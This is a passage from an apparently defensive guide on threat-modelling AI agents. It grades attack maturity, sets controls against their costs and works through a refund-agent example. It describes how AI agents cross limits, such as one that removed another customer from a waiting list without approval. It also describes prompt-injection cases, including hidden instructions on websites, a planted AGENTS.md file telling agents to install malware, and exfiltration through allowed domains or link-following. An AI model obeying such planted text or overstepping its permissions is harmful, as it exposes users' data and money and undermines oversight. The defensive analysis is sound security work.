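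Membership inference is of little use to a thief, because an attacker must already have all or most of a person's record and learns only whether the model's developer had it too. A thief who wants medical records would do better to look for an unprotected server, like the one that exposed a face-recognition company's training data. The most likely users may be people with legitimate motives, such as an author who suspects that a company trained a model on a pirated book. A malicious user would leave almost no trace, because the queries look like ordinary use.

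Patches have occasionally worked on real products, as in the road-sign tests, but an attacker usually has an easier method, such as covering the sign. Patches would also leave physical evidence, so a wave of such attacks would be hard to miss.

A hospital that trains models on patients' records should still consider membership inference, because privacy law may require it to protect against disclosure whether or not criminals are interested. A carmaker has to consider altered road signs because one successful attack could kill someone. The email assistant's threat model needs only a line on each of these threats, recording why the team set it aside.

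### Where each attack stood in late 2026

The levels below come from applying MITRE's three definitions to the cases described here. They may differ from the grades in ATLAS, which divides attacks into narrower techniques. Where an attack has no well-documented victim, the third column lists the people it would most likely harm.

| Attack type | Maturity level | Typical victim | Latest evidence |
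|---|---|---|---|
| Supply-chain compromise | Realised | Organisations that install or update AI software | October 2026, second LiteLLM compromise |
| Exposed services and ordinary flaws | Realised | Organisations with unpatched servers or leaked keys | October 2026, break-in at LiteLLM's agent platform |
| Indirect prompt injection | Realised, with much better evidence of attempts than of harm | Software projects and companies whose agents read strangers' text | February 2026 for the attempt on Claude Code, April 2026 for payloads on websites |
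| Manipulated memory and recommendations | Realised, if businesses count as threat actors | People who ask assistants for advice | February 2026, Microsoft's report |
| Model extraction | Realised | Developers who sell access to their own models | February 2026, Google's and Anthropic's reports |
| Evasion with cheap tricks | Realised | Government agencies, banks and users of email | May 2026, malware padded with useless code |
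| Evasion with optimised changes | Demonstrated | Owners of detectors and filters | September 2026, experts' finding of no large-scale use |
| Poisoning of systems that learn from users | Realised | The system's owner | 2016, Tay |
| Backdoors in language models' training data | Feasible | Users of the affected model | October 2025, the 250-document experiment |
| Membership inference | Feasible | People whose records a developer used | Research only |
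| Physical patches | Demonstrated | Road users and operators of cameras | 2024, tests on real cars |

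## How demonstrations turn into attacks over time

A maturity level describes a technique at one point in time, and some techniques move up much faster than others. Attackers were using indirect prompt injection less than three years after researchers named it. Researchers have known since 2013 how to fool vision models with slightly altered images, but criminals still have little use for the method.

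### Indirect prompt injection since 2023

In February 2023, Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" in a paper. They hid instructions in a web page, and when Microsoft's Bing chatbot read the page, it tried to coax personal details out of its user. Chatbots could do little more than produce text at the time, so an attacker still had to fool the user.

Researchers then found the same weakness in products that could do more. EchoLeak, which Microsoft fixed in 2025, could make a company's assistant leak private data. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026. Researchers at Salt Labs attacked Manus, an agent that can read a user's Gmail. Manus detected ordinary hidden instructions and stopped, so the researchers disguised a harmless test program as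 odd-looking code. According to TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email*, Manus ran the program and warned the user only afterwards. Its developer has since fixed the flaw.

By then, attackers had started too. In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group listed five pieces of malware with new AI features and marked three as seen in real operations. One of the three, FRUITSHELL, contains prompts meant to get it past AI-powered security software. Another, QUIETVAULT, uses AI tools already installed on the victim's computer to search for passwords and keys, but attackers first have to get it onto the computer by other means.

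In May and June 2026, two waves of self-spreading malware used the configuration files of AI coding assistants, according to SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits*. OpenAI confirmed that the first wave had compromised two employees' devices. But the malware spread through software packages, so this harm isn't evidence that an assistant followed instructions in a stranger's text.

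Researchers also reported payloads on websites in 2026. Besides the fake software library, Zscaler found an imitation of DeBank, a site for tracking cryptocurrency, with hidden text instructing AI agents to treat it as the real site. Two of the models Zscaler tested treated the imitation as genuine, but only when they couldn't compare it with the real site.

In October, the company Forever Security found a file on a customer's computer that looked like engineering notes but told AI agents to install malware, according to TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware*. The file was named AGENTS.md, and coding agents treat files with that name as a source of instructions. Forever Security thinks a compromised website put it in the downloads folder without the user clicking anything. The company stopped the attack before it did any meaningful damage,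 then got the same trick to work in tests on two leading coding agents. The file is strong evidence that someone attempted an attack, and the tests suggest it could have succeeded.

Ordinary businesses also use the technique. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that Alibaba Cloud sent AI agents prompts asking for data from the computers the agents ran on. The company describes this as a measure against abuse and says it will stop.

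### Altered images since 2013

In December 2013, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues showed that changes to an image too small for a person to notice could make a vision model classify a school bus as an ostrich. Other researchers soon found that some altered images still fooled models after being printed, and by 2018 they had fooled models by putting stickers on a stop sign.

Few attackers took up these techniques, though the demonstrations had seemed to be moving steadily towards criminal use. In September 2026, the experts Pustozerova and colleagues consulted still saw no large-scale use of optimised attacks.

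### Why attackers adopted one and not the other

| Condition | Altered images | Hidden instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff | A wrong label, which the attacker still has to turn into money | A file or payment that the agent may send by itself |
| Deployed targets | Few systems where a stranger profits from a wrong label | Agents in mailboxes, browsers and coding tools |
| Cost | Expertise, and often a similar model to practise on | Often a paragraph of English |
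| Reliability | Stickers worked in 2 of 30 combinations on real cars | Often low per attempt, but thousands of attempts are cheap |
| Ready-made tools | Free research software since 2016 | Published wording that anyone can copy |
| Easier alternatives | Covering the sign or cropping the video | Phishing and stolen passwords |

The payoff and the number of targets probably explain most of the difference. The investment firm Menlo Ventures reports that 36% of consumers have given AI agents access to their email and 20% to their financial accounts, according to TechRadar. Hardly anyone had such an agent when Greshake and colleagues wrote their paper.

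Ready-made tools matter more once an attack is profitable. Free software for altering images has existed for a decade without creating much crime, because the attack it made easier was unprofitable. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals were developing tools for indirect prompt injection by August 2026.

Prompt injection may have been held back by its unreliability. Google notes that attackers used to consider it exotic and difficult, and that AI systems often failed to carry out malicious actions even after being hijacked. As assistants get better at their jobs, they also become more useful to anyone who hijacks them. But developers have made some models much harder to hijack, so attacks could become either more or less reliable.

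Confirmed harm from injection is still rare, partly because attackers have easier alternatives. In large organisations, 88% of incidents began with phishing, misuse of valid accounts, or attacks on public-facing applications or remote services, according to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*.

Any of these conditions can change. For example, agents that work from screenshots could make altered images profitable, because an attacker gains more by changing what an agent clicks than by causing a wrong label.

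### How AI changes attackers' costs

In the earlier example of a rival firm that wanted a $20,000 contract, a fake login page ($200, with a 15% chance of success) was a better choice than a hidden instruction ($4,000, with a 30% chance). Suppose AI cuts both costs by 90%:

- Hidden instruction: 0.30 × $20,000 − $400 = $5,600
- Fake page: 0.15 × $20,000 − $20 = $2,980

The rival would now choose the hidden instruction, although neither attack has become more likely to work. When labour is cheap, the chance of success matters more than the price. Cheap labour also makes it worthwhile to attack victims who have little to steal. A 1% chance of stealing $1,000 is worth $10, which justifies an attempt that costs $2 but not one that costs $50.

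So far, attackers seem to be using AI mostly to make familiar methods faster and cheaper. On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. Attackers were using agent software designed for security testing, together with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) lists the advantages the NCSC sees in these tools: they work faster than people, search exhaustively, learn from failures at once and cost little to run. But the weaknesses they exploit are not new, and standard security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks. The tools also generate so much activity that defenders can easily detect them, though the NCSC warns that later versions may be stealthier.

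The attackers need little skill. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina. The attacker named the target and asked an AI agent for a way in, without explaining how to look for one. After 90 minutes the agent had found and exploited a common type of database flaw.

The NCSC had predicted much of this, saying that by 2027 AI tools would almost certainly make attackers better at exploiting known flaws. It expected more attacks and greater impact from existing methods rather than new kinds of threat, according to ITPro's *AI-enabled cyber attacks exacerbated by digital divide in UK*.

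In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group described an exception. Criminals had an exploit for a previously unknown flaw and had probably developed it with AI. The exploit bypassed the second step of a login but still required a valid password. Google found it before the criminals could carry out their planned mass attack.

Attacks that use AI also matter to companies that deploy AI systems. The NCSC warns that attackers can now find a forgotten key in minutes, and a forgotten key let the attacker into LiteLLM's agent platform in October.

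### Anthropic's study of banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), an Anthropic study, covers 832 of the accounts that Anthropic banned in the year to March 2026. The researchers kept only accounts with enough detail to match against MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue. They gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding points for the threat the person posed, the model's contribution, and the actual or potential impact.

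The share of accounts with a risk score of medium or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second six. Most people used the models to prepare attacks, and 560 (67%) developed malware. Only 54 (6.5%) used a model for *lateral movement*, spreading from one computer to others inside a victim's network. Those 54 had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts.

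Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise, because the riskier share would grow if Anthropic became better at spotting serious attackers, even if the attackers hadn't changed. The researchers also see more people asking for help inside networks they have already entered, which better detection alone would not obviously explain.

Anthropic designed the scoring method, and the scores don't measure damage. Because the method adds marks together, someone who builds working malware can score highly without any known victim. Lateral movement is also one of the most heavily weighted activities, so the high average for those 54 accounts is partly a result of the method.

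The study also covers only users whom one company caught. It doesn't include attackers who run open models on their own computers. The 6.5% therefore applies to well-documented, banned users of Claude, and the figure for attackers in general could be very different.

Technical skill was also a poor guide to risk in the study. Its correlation with the rest of the risk score was only 0.28, where 1 would be a perfect match. The typical account used 16 different attack techniques, which five years ago might have indicated a well-resourced operation. The bulk fraudster in the email assistant's threat model may therefore be able to do things the team had expected only from a specialist.

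### Wait for evidence or prepare early?

Some defenders would prepare only for attacks already seen in the field, because budgets are finite and attackers exploit only about 1.4% of recorded software flaws. A company that had started paying for adversarial training in 2014 would have spent twelve years defending against calculated changes to images, while real attackers cropped and blurred the images instead. Early defences can also be the wrong ones. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks and broke most of the 12 published defences they tested. Gavish writes that indirect prompt injection isn't a problem anyone solves and moves on from. A company that buys a defence early may therefore have to replace it before the first attack.

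Others would start earlier because defences take longer to build than attacks take to spread. David Chismon of the NCSC argues in ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* that the main obstacles for defenders are organisational. Before a new security monitoring team can catch anything, the company has to settle legal questions, agree policies and export data from live systems. Attackers can start using a new tool the day they download it, and they don't mind if it breaks something.

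Suppose an attack hits 1 in 10,000 companies in the month it is first reported, and the rate doubles every month. If a company waits for that report before starting to install a control, and installation takes one month, the monthly risk will be 2 in 10,000 when the control is ready. If installation takes nine months, the risk will have reached 512 in 10,000, or about 5%. Few attacks keep doubling for that long, but the first public report may come months after the first attack.

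AI capabilities can jump between reviews too. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into a simulated company network with strong security, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra did so in every completed run, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The models ran without their usual safeguards, and the NCSC's Peter Haigh cautions that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. He still wants organisations to act now, mostly by taking measures the NCSC has recommended for years.

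The right policy depends on the threat and on the control:

| Fact | Favours waiting | Favours preparing early |
|---|---|---|
| Time needed to install the control | Days | Many months |
| Value of the control if the attack never comes | None | It also stops other attacks or accidents |
| Visibility | Victims notice at once | Victims may never notice |
| Effort per target | Each target needs new expert work | One text works on thousands of targets |
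| Worst damage | Small and reversible | Large or permanent |

For the email assistant, most of these facts are reasons to prepare early against hidden instructions. Barring the assistant from writing to new outside addresses is easy before launch and would also prevent some honest mistakes. Most of the facts are also reasons to wait before buying protection against altered images, because a wrong label in this system would do little damage. A team that decides to wait should write down what would change its mind.

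### Signs that should raise a threat's grade

| Sign | Where to watch for it |
|---|---|
| Criminals sell or share a ready-made tool for the attack | Google Threat Intelligence Group's reports, which cover underground forums |
| Malware moves from experimental to real use | The same reports, which have listed the status of each piece of malware |
| Payloads start to copy published research | New scans of the web by Google and academic researchers |
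| A victim or investigator confirms a compromise | New case studies in MITRE ATLAS and OWASP's quarterly round-up of exploits |
| Attackers exploit a flaw in a product the company uses | CISA's catalogue and the vendor's security notices |
| Attacks succeed more often with the product's safeguards on | The vendor's system cards and independent tests |
| Many more organisations give agents the same access | Surveys of AI use and vendors' announcements |
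| An easier route closes | The company's own IT department, for example when phishing stops working |
| Someone tries the attack on the company | Mail searches, access logs and planted decoys |

The sale of an attack tool is only a reason to expect attempted attacks, and counts of such tools can overstate malicious use. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports that the security firm Infrawatch found 10,848 services running agent-based attack software on 8,105 hosts. Some of those hosts may belong to testers, because the software began as a tool for legitimate testing.

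The NCSC also recommends *honeytokens*, which are false credentials or files placed where no legitimate user would go. The company could put an invented password in an old email that the assistant can read, and set up an alert for any attempt to log in with it. An alert would mean that somebody had got into the mailbox, or that the assistant had leaked the password or tried to use it.

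## Choosing which controls to fund first

Planting a false password costs almost nothing, so a company can do it without much debate. Most other controls take money or staff time, so a team that has mapped its system and graded its threats still has to decide which controls to fund first.

### Expected loss and the break-even probability

The usual starting point is an estimate of what each threat costs in an average year:

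expected yearly loss = attempts per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × loss per success

A control's value is the expected loss it removes minus what it costs.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the email assistant receives 200 emails a year with hidden instructions, that one in 1,000 succeeds, and that each success costs $50,000. The expected yearly loss is 200 × 0.001 × $50,000 = $10,000. Having a person approve every message to a new outside address might prevent 90% of the loss and cost $4,000 in staff time, for a net saving of $9,000 − $4,000 = $5,000 a year. An injection classifier, a separate program that looks for hidden instructions, might prevent 70% of the loss and cost $6,000, for a net saving of $7,000 − $6,000 = $1,000 a year.

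The team should redo the calculation after each purchase, because buying one control can make the other not worth buying. Once the approval step is in place, only $1,000 of expected loss remains, and the classifier would cost $6,000 to remove $700 of it.

The team will rarely know the number of attempts or their chance of success. It can instead work out how likely a successful attack would have to be for a control to just pay for itself:

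break-even probability = yearly cost of the control ÷ (share of the loss it prevents × loss per success)

The approval step breaks even if the yearly chance of a successful attack is $4,000 ÷ (0.9 × $50,000), or about 9%, which is one success every 11 years. The classifier breaks even at about 17%, or one every six years. If two colleagues put the yearly chance at 15% and 60%, they can agree on the approval step, because it pays for itself on either estimate. The classifier pays for itself only on the higher estimate, so they need to settle their disagreement before buying it.

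Raff and colleagues apply the same reasoning to adversarial training, which makes a model more resistant to attack but usually less accurate. Let *A* be the ordinary model's accuracy, *p* the share of its inputs that are attacks, and *z* the accuracy lost through adversarial training. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model and that all mistakes are equally harmful. Leaving aside the computing it requires, the training breaks even when *z* = *A* × *p*. For a model that is 95% accurate and receives 1% attacks, *z* is 0.95 percentage points, so the resistant model has to be at least 94.05% accurate. If only one input in 10,000 is an attack, the break-even loss is less than 0.01 points. Adversarial training can also easily take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary training.

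The acceptable loss of accuracy depends heavily on whether all mistakes are assumed to cost the same. Raff and colleagues give the example of a bank that mistakenly approves a loan. An honest borrower may return the money, while a fraudster may already have moved it abroad. If a mistake caused by an attacker costs ten times as much as an ordinary one, their equation allows a loss of about 8.7 points of accuracy instead of 0.95.

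A company can also measure *p* instead of guessing it. Raff and colleagues recommend checking a random sample of the model's decisions by hand. If a sample of 300 contains no attacks, the company can be about 95% confident that attacks make up less than 1% of its inputs.

### Where expected values mislead

An average yearly loss doesn't distinguish many small losses from one enormous loss. A 0.1% yearly chance of losing $10 million has the same expected cost, $10,000 a year, as a $50,000 loss every five years. A company with $2 million in the bank could absorb the $50,000 losses, but the $10 million loss would bankrupt it. The team should therefore decide how large a loss the company could survive, and block any route to a larger one, even if that route looks very unlikely.

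OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) uses the term "maximum completed effect" for the most serious thing an agent can do before someone or something else has to make an independent decision. The team can usually identify this from its map of the system without estimating any probabilities.

Expected-value estimates also go wrong when they treat linked failures as independent. If two email filters each miss 10% of attacks and their mistakes are independent, only 1% of attacks get past both. But if both filters were trained on the same list of known attacks, an attack that gets past one will often get past the other, and the combined miss rate could be close to 10%.

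Separate systems can fail together too. Attackers poisoned LiteLLM in March 2026, and Help Net Security describes it as the gateway to language models for dozens of agent frameworks. A company that runs three agents, each on a different one of these frameworks, might list three small risks, but one malicious release could hit all the agents on the same day. The average yearly loss would be the same as if the risks were unrelated, but the loss on the worst day would be three times as large.

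The most common problem is probably false precision. If each of the three numbers behind the $10,000 estimate could be ten times too high or too low, the true figure could be anywhere from $10 to $10 million. Ranking threats by expected loss to the nearest dollar mostly means ranking guesses, so the team should write down a range for each number and check whether the decision changes within that range.

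### Limiting damage or stopping one attack

Some controls limit the damage whatever caused it:

| Control | What it limits | For the email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | What the assistant can reach | It can search order records but not salaries. |
| Spending cap | How much money it can use up | The model vendor stops the service at $50 a day. |
| Restricted outbound connections | Where data can go | It can't load images or open links. |
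| Approval of irreversible actions | Mistakes that nobody can undo | A person checks any contract before it leaves. |
| Pinned dependencies | When new software gets in | The company installs only exact versions that it has checked. |
| Logs | How long a problem goes unnoticed | The system records every action where the assistant can't edit it. |

Other controls, such as adversarial training, injection classifiers and *differential privacy*, each defend against one type of attack. Differential privacy protects the people in a model's training data by adding a measured amount of randomness, so that the trained model depends very little on any one person's record.

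When the evidence about threats is weak, controls that limit damage are usually the better choice, because they can pay for themselves through threats the team has misjudged or never thought of. Suppose three things could make the assistant send a contract to a stranger: a hidden instruction, an overeager attempt to finish a task, and a mistyped address. If each has a 4% chance of happening in a year, the combined chance is about 12%. The approval step works against all three, and 12% is above the 9% it needs to break even. The classifier needs 17% to break even but works against only the hidden instruction, which has a 4% chance of happening.

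Accidents also affect which controls are worth funding first. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), a government cyber agency, described an AI agent that removed another customer from a waiting list to get what its user wanted. The user hadn't explicitly approved this, and the agent couldn't undo it. An injection classifier wouldn't have helped, because there was no injection to detect, but a rule that the agent could change only its own user's booking would have prevented the problem.

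Controls that limit damage have drawbacks besides their price. Pinning a version keeps out malicious updates, but it also keeps out security fixes until somebody checks them. OpenAI warns that controls that make ordinary work difficult can push people towards unsupervised tools. If employees start pasting customers' emails into personal chatbot accounts, the company is probably worse off than before.

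Attack-specific controls are the right choice when the model's answer is what the attacker wants. A malware detector has no permissions to take away, and the damage is done as soon as it classifies a malicious file as safe. Anyone could install the Cylance antivirus product at home and practise attacking it in private, and Raff and colleagues conclude that making its model more robust was one of the few workable remedies.

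Differential privacy is useful for a similar reason. Once a company has released a model trained on medical records, no login or spending cap can remove what the model has learned. The method reduces accuracy somewhat, but Raff and colleagues point out that the US Census Bureau, Google and Microsoft have all used it in practice.

Raff and colleagues also recommend robust models for banks, governments and their suppliers, and companies whose models go into other companies' products. These organisations face attackers with enough time or money to try everything. The researchers want other companies to keep robustness in their long-term plans, because attacking the model will eventually become the easiest route if a company blocks all the others.

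### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Two widely used rules help a team quickly decide which permissions to remove. Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", set out the older one in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). An agent is in danger if it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out.

The rule is a small threat model. The asset is private data, and the attacker is anyone who can put text in front of the agent. To steal the data, the attacker needs the agent to read the text, fetch the data and send it out. Removing any one of these abilities stops the theft, even if the agent obeys every hidden instruction it reads.

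Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea. In one session, an agent working without supervision should have at most two of these properties:

- it processes untrustworthy inputs
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- it can change things or communicate with the outside

The last property is broader than Willison's because it includes actions such as deleting a file. An agent that needs all three properties should have its actions approved by a person or checked in some other reliable way.

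The email assistant has all three properties and is almost the same as Meta's example. The company could let it read only messages from trusted senders, but then it couldn't help with new customers. The company could remove its access to the mailbox and files, but then it would have little information to use in its replies. Most companies would probably choose the remaining option, which is to let it send messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft.

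Both rules leave out a lot. According to Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), the diagram for Meta's rule labels every overlap between two properties "Safe", but Meta's text lists spam, agents' mistakes and excessive privileges among the problems that the rule doesn't solve. An assistant with no private data could still send insulting replies under the company's name. Neither rule would have stopped the thieves who poisoned LiteLLM. A limit that applies to one session can also fail if the assistant saves a stranger's instruction in its notes and reads it in the next session.

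It is also hard to be sure that an ability has been removed. Willison's *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"* includes several products whose makers had restricted outbound connections but left a gap. Claude Cowork, an office agent, could contact only a short list of sites. One of them was Anthropic's own service, so researchers got the agent to upload a user's files to an attacker's Anthropic account. Claude's chat assistant couldn't open web addresses it had made up, but it could follow links on a page it had already opened. A researcher built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet and got the assistant to spell out its user's name by following them. Anthropic has since closed that gap.

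Willison still thinks outbound connections are generally the easiest of the three abilities to restrict without making an agent useless. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, which became available in June 2026, restricts them with fixed rules that hidden text cannot override, although a hidden instruction could still distort an answer. OpenAI's head of security says the mode is meant for people at higher risk, because it also removes some useful features.

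### What approval prompts cost in attention

Both the Rule of Two and the approval step in the earlier calculation depend on a person who reads what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding assistant approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably harmless, so Anthropic also ran an experiment. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding task and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

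The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an employee would. Anthropic also published the results to support a new feature that replaces most prompts with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. But even if employees caught three times as many dangerous requests as the testers did, they would still miss more than half.

The staff time for the approval step costs the same as before. If the step prevents 13.6% of the loss instead of 90%, its break-even probability therefore rises from 9% to about 59%, or one successful attack every 20 months.

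The remedy is to ask less often. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval and 3% of individual requests. Some of those rejections will mean only that the user wanted a different plan, but they suggest that people read the longer, less frequent questions. OpenAI recommends showing the reviewer the proposed effect and the destination. "Send the Miller contract to an address we have never written to" is much easier to judge than "Allow email access?"

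Automatic checks can take over some of the routine decisions. In a test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 attempts at indirect prompt injection succeeded against its newest models in auto mode, with the check on. Fewer than one attempt in 1,000 succeeded with the check off, so the models themselves provided nearly all of the protection. OpenAI's equivalent gives a better idea of what a check can add, because it cut the success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%.

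Willison accepts that an automatic check is better than constant prompts but wants more independent evidence. He describes an attack that such a check might miss, in which a software package's instructions tell the agent to download a second package before running the tests. The download looks routine, but the second package steals the data. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves.

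### Official advice on prompt injection

Government agencies now treat prompt injection as a risk to contain. David C, a technical director at the NCSC, explains why in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025). In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form. Programmers can prevent this completely by telling the database which part of a request is data. A language model doesn't separate data from instructions, so prompt injection may never be completely fixed. David C prefers to treat the model as a "confusable deputy", a trusted system that an attacker can trick into misusing its access. If a company can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be unsuitable.

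He recommends that when a model reads text from somebody, its privileges should drop to what that person would have. This rule came out of an online discussion between Willison and another programmer. While the email assistant reads a stranger's message, it should be able to do only what the company would let that stranger do. He also advises companies to log failed actions, since an attacker will probably need several attempts and the early failures may reveal the attack.

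The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, is stricter. It says organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and should consider whether a repetitive task needs doing at all. Reading an employee's whole mailbox is hardly a non-sensitive task. To follow the advice, the company could start the assistant on a shared mailbox for delivery questions and add permissions as it proves reliable. ASIS International's *Agentic AI safety guidance* quotes the agencies' closing advice to put "resilience, reversibility, and risk containment over efficiency gains".

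Google uses several layers of defence for the assistant in its office software. Gavish describes fixed rules, such as asking the user to confirm an action or removing suspicious web addresses, along with trained classifiers, language models that look for attacks, and further training of the main Gemini model. When a new attack appears, Google can update the fixed rules by changing a setting, which is much faster than retraining a model. Google runs simulated attacks with and without each defence to see how much that defence adds. A company could ask its vendor for the same comparison before paying for another layer.

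The value of an imperfect filter depends on how many times an attacker can try. Vendors often advertise that their product catches 95% of attacks, which Willison calls a failing grade in web security. A 95% filter would remove 95% of the expected loss from a fraudster who sends each company one email, and few controls do better. If an attacker can send 50 different versions, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%, assuming the attempts are independent. The filter is therefore a reasonable purchase against bulk fraud, but it shouldn't be the only control protecting the contract from a determined rival. OpenAI similarly distinguishes advisory checks from limits that software enforces, and says that advisory checks should never be the only protection against something that must not happen.

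### When measures outside the model are enough

Raff and colleagues argue that most companies don't need a robust model, because they can make an attack difficult or pointless by changing the system around the model. They suggest requiring a credit card or a security key before anyone can query a model, which makes every attack harder. Retraining the model every few months can make an attacker's preparation obsolete. A digital signature on each training example would show whether anyone had changed it since it was collected. In the case of Microsoft's chatbot Tay, a person could have reviewed each update before it went live.

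They also considered poisoning unrealistic, and attacks that need full knowledge of the model impractical. They saw only evasion by outsiders with limited knowledge as a realistic reason to want a robust model. These were their own estimates from 2023, and later evidence counts against some of them. They doubted that anyone would bother to steal a model when building one was easier, but Google and Anthropic have since reported large campaigns to copy theirs. The 250-document experiment has also weakened their case that poisoning takes too much effort.

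Agents strengthen part of the argument, because an agent's permissions offer many more places to set limits than a classifier's label does. But several of the suggested measures don't carry over to agents. An email assistant can't demand a credit card from everyone who writes to it. A signature on a document shows that it is unaltered, not that its author was honest. And if a website plants a recommendation in an assistant's memory, the assistant can give slanted advice without exceeding its permissions, so the only defences left are a more resistant model, cleaner memory or a sceptical reader.

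### Controls the law requires anyway

The law requires some controls whether or not they pass a cost-benefit test. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure, with measures against attacks such as data poisoning and adversarial examples where appropriate. A provider of such a system can't ignore poisoning just because criminals have rarely used it.

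The duty doesn't apply yet. Under *Article 113*, as amended in 2026, the section containing Article 15 applies to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, from 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) gives the date as 2 August 2028. The delay should give European standards bodies time to finish their technical standards. A provider that follows the published standards will be presumed to comply with the law.

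A team should treat a duty like this as a fixed requirement and look for the cheapest good way to meet it. Field evidence still matters, because the words "where appropriate" let the team match its effort to the risk. A provider of hiring software might sign its training data and test the system with crudely altered CVs before considering adversarial training. This duty probably doesn't apply to the company with the email assistant, but that company must already support its staff's understanding of AI, which could include teaching them to recognise suspicious approval requests.

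### What organisations have in place

Surveys suggest that many organisations lack the basic controls that limit damage. According to Kiteworks' *CISA Drew the Red Lines on Agentic AI*, 63% of organisations can't enforce limits on what their agents are used for, 60% can't quickly stop an agent that misbehaves, and 55% can't isolate AI systems from the rest of their network. Kiteworks is a vendor quoting its own research, so it has a reason to emphasise the gaps. Only 37% of organisations have a policy for detecting *shadow AI*, the AI tools that employees use without approval, according to IBM figures cited in OWASP's study and reported by Help Net Security.

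These figures measure missing controls, so they don't show whether the same organisations are spending money on classifiers or adversarial training instead. For a company that can't stop its own agent, though, a working off switch is probably a better first purchase than another filter. OpenAI points out that the switch has to both end the agent's task and cancel its login, because ending the task may leave the login valid on other systems, and cancelling the login may not stop work already under way.

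## A worked example: a customer-support agent that can issue refunds

An online shop that sells household goods plans to let an AI agent answer its support email. The agent will read customers' messages and photos, look up their orders and issue refunds without human approval. The shop and the figures in its calculations are invented, but the evidence about fraud and other companies' support agents is real.

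### What the agent can reach

The shop gets 40,000 support emails a year, and each one follows the same route:

1. The email and any photos arrive at the shop's mail server.
2. A program adds the refund policy and the customer's order record, then sends everything to a language model.
3. The model returns a reply, a refund request or both. A vendor runs the model, which the shop has fine-tuned (trained further) on old support conversations.
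4. The program emails the reply to the customer and sends any refund request to the payment company, with an access key to show that the request comes from the shop.

The team draws one trust boundary where customers' text and photos enter the prompt, and another where the model's answer becomes a refund or a promise made on the shop's behalf. Two more boundaries are easy to forget, one where the program's server installs third-party software and one where the payment company accepts requests from anyone who has the API key.

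The old conversations also belong on the map, because they contain customers' names and complaints, and anyone who emails the agent is in effect querying a model trained on them.

At worst, the agent could use its refund tool to refund every recent order in full. It could also use the order lookup to give somebody's home address to a stranger.

### Six threats and their attackers

| Threat | Attacker and goal | Access and knowledge | Budget and tolerance of failure | Maturity level |
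|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injected instructions in an email | A customer who wants money back on goods they keep | Can email the agent and read its replies | A few minutes per attempt, and can fail many times | Realised |
| AI-made photo of damage | A customer or an organised ring, after free goods | Knows that the shop refunds on a photo | Almost nothing per photo, and can fail often | Realised |
| Compromised software package | A criminal group that sells stolen passwords | Controls a package the shop installs, and may never have heard of the shop | Weeks of work, spread over thousands of victims | Realised |
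| Stolen access key | A thief who wants to pay refunds to their own cards | Has found the key in a leaked file | A few hours, and needs only one working key | Realised |
| Membership inference | Someone who wants to prove that a certain person complained to the shop | Can query the model, and already has most of the person's message | Days of expert work for very little gain | Feasible |
| Agent exceeds its instructions | No attacker, only an agent trying to satisfy a customer | Has the refund tool and the order records | The shop pays for every attempt | None, because MITRE's levels don't cover accidents |

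MITRE's top level requires an attack on an AI system, so the grade for faked photos depends on whether a person or software decides the claim. Deceiving a shop assistant with a faked photo is ordinary fraud with a new tool, but the same photo becomes an attack on AI when software makes the decision. This has already happened in China, where one worker at a shopping platform told researchers that its chatbot might treat an AI-generated image as a genuine quality problem.

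### The evidence on faked damage photos

Many shops refund cheap goods based on a photo because shipping and inspecting a return can cost more than the item is worth. As Practical Ecommerce's *Fraud Prevention* points out, this works only if the photo shows the actual product.

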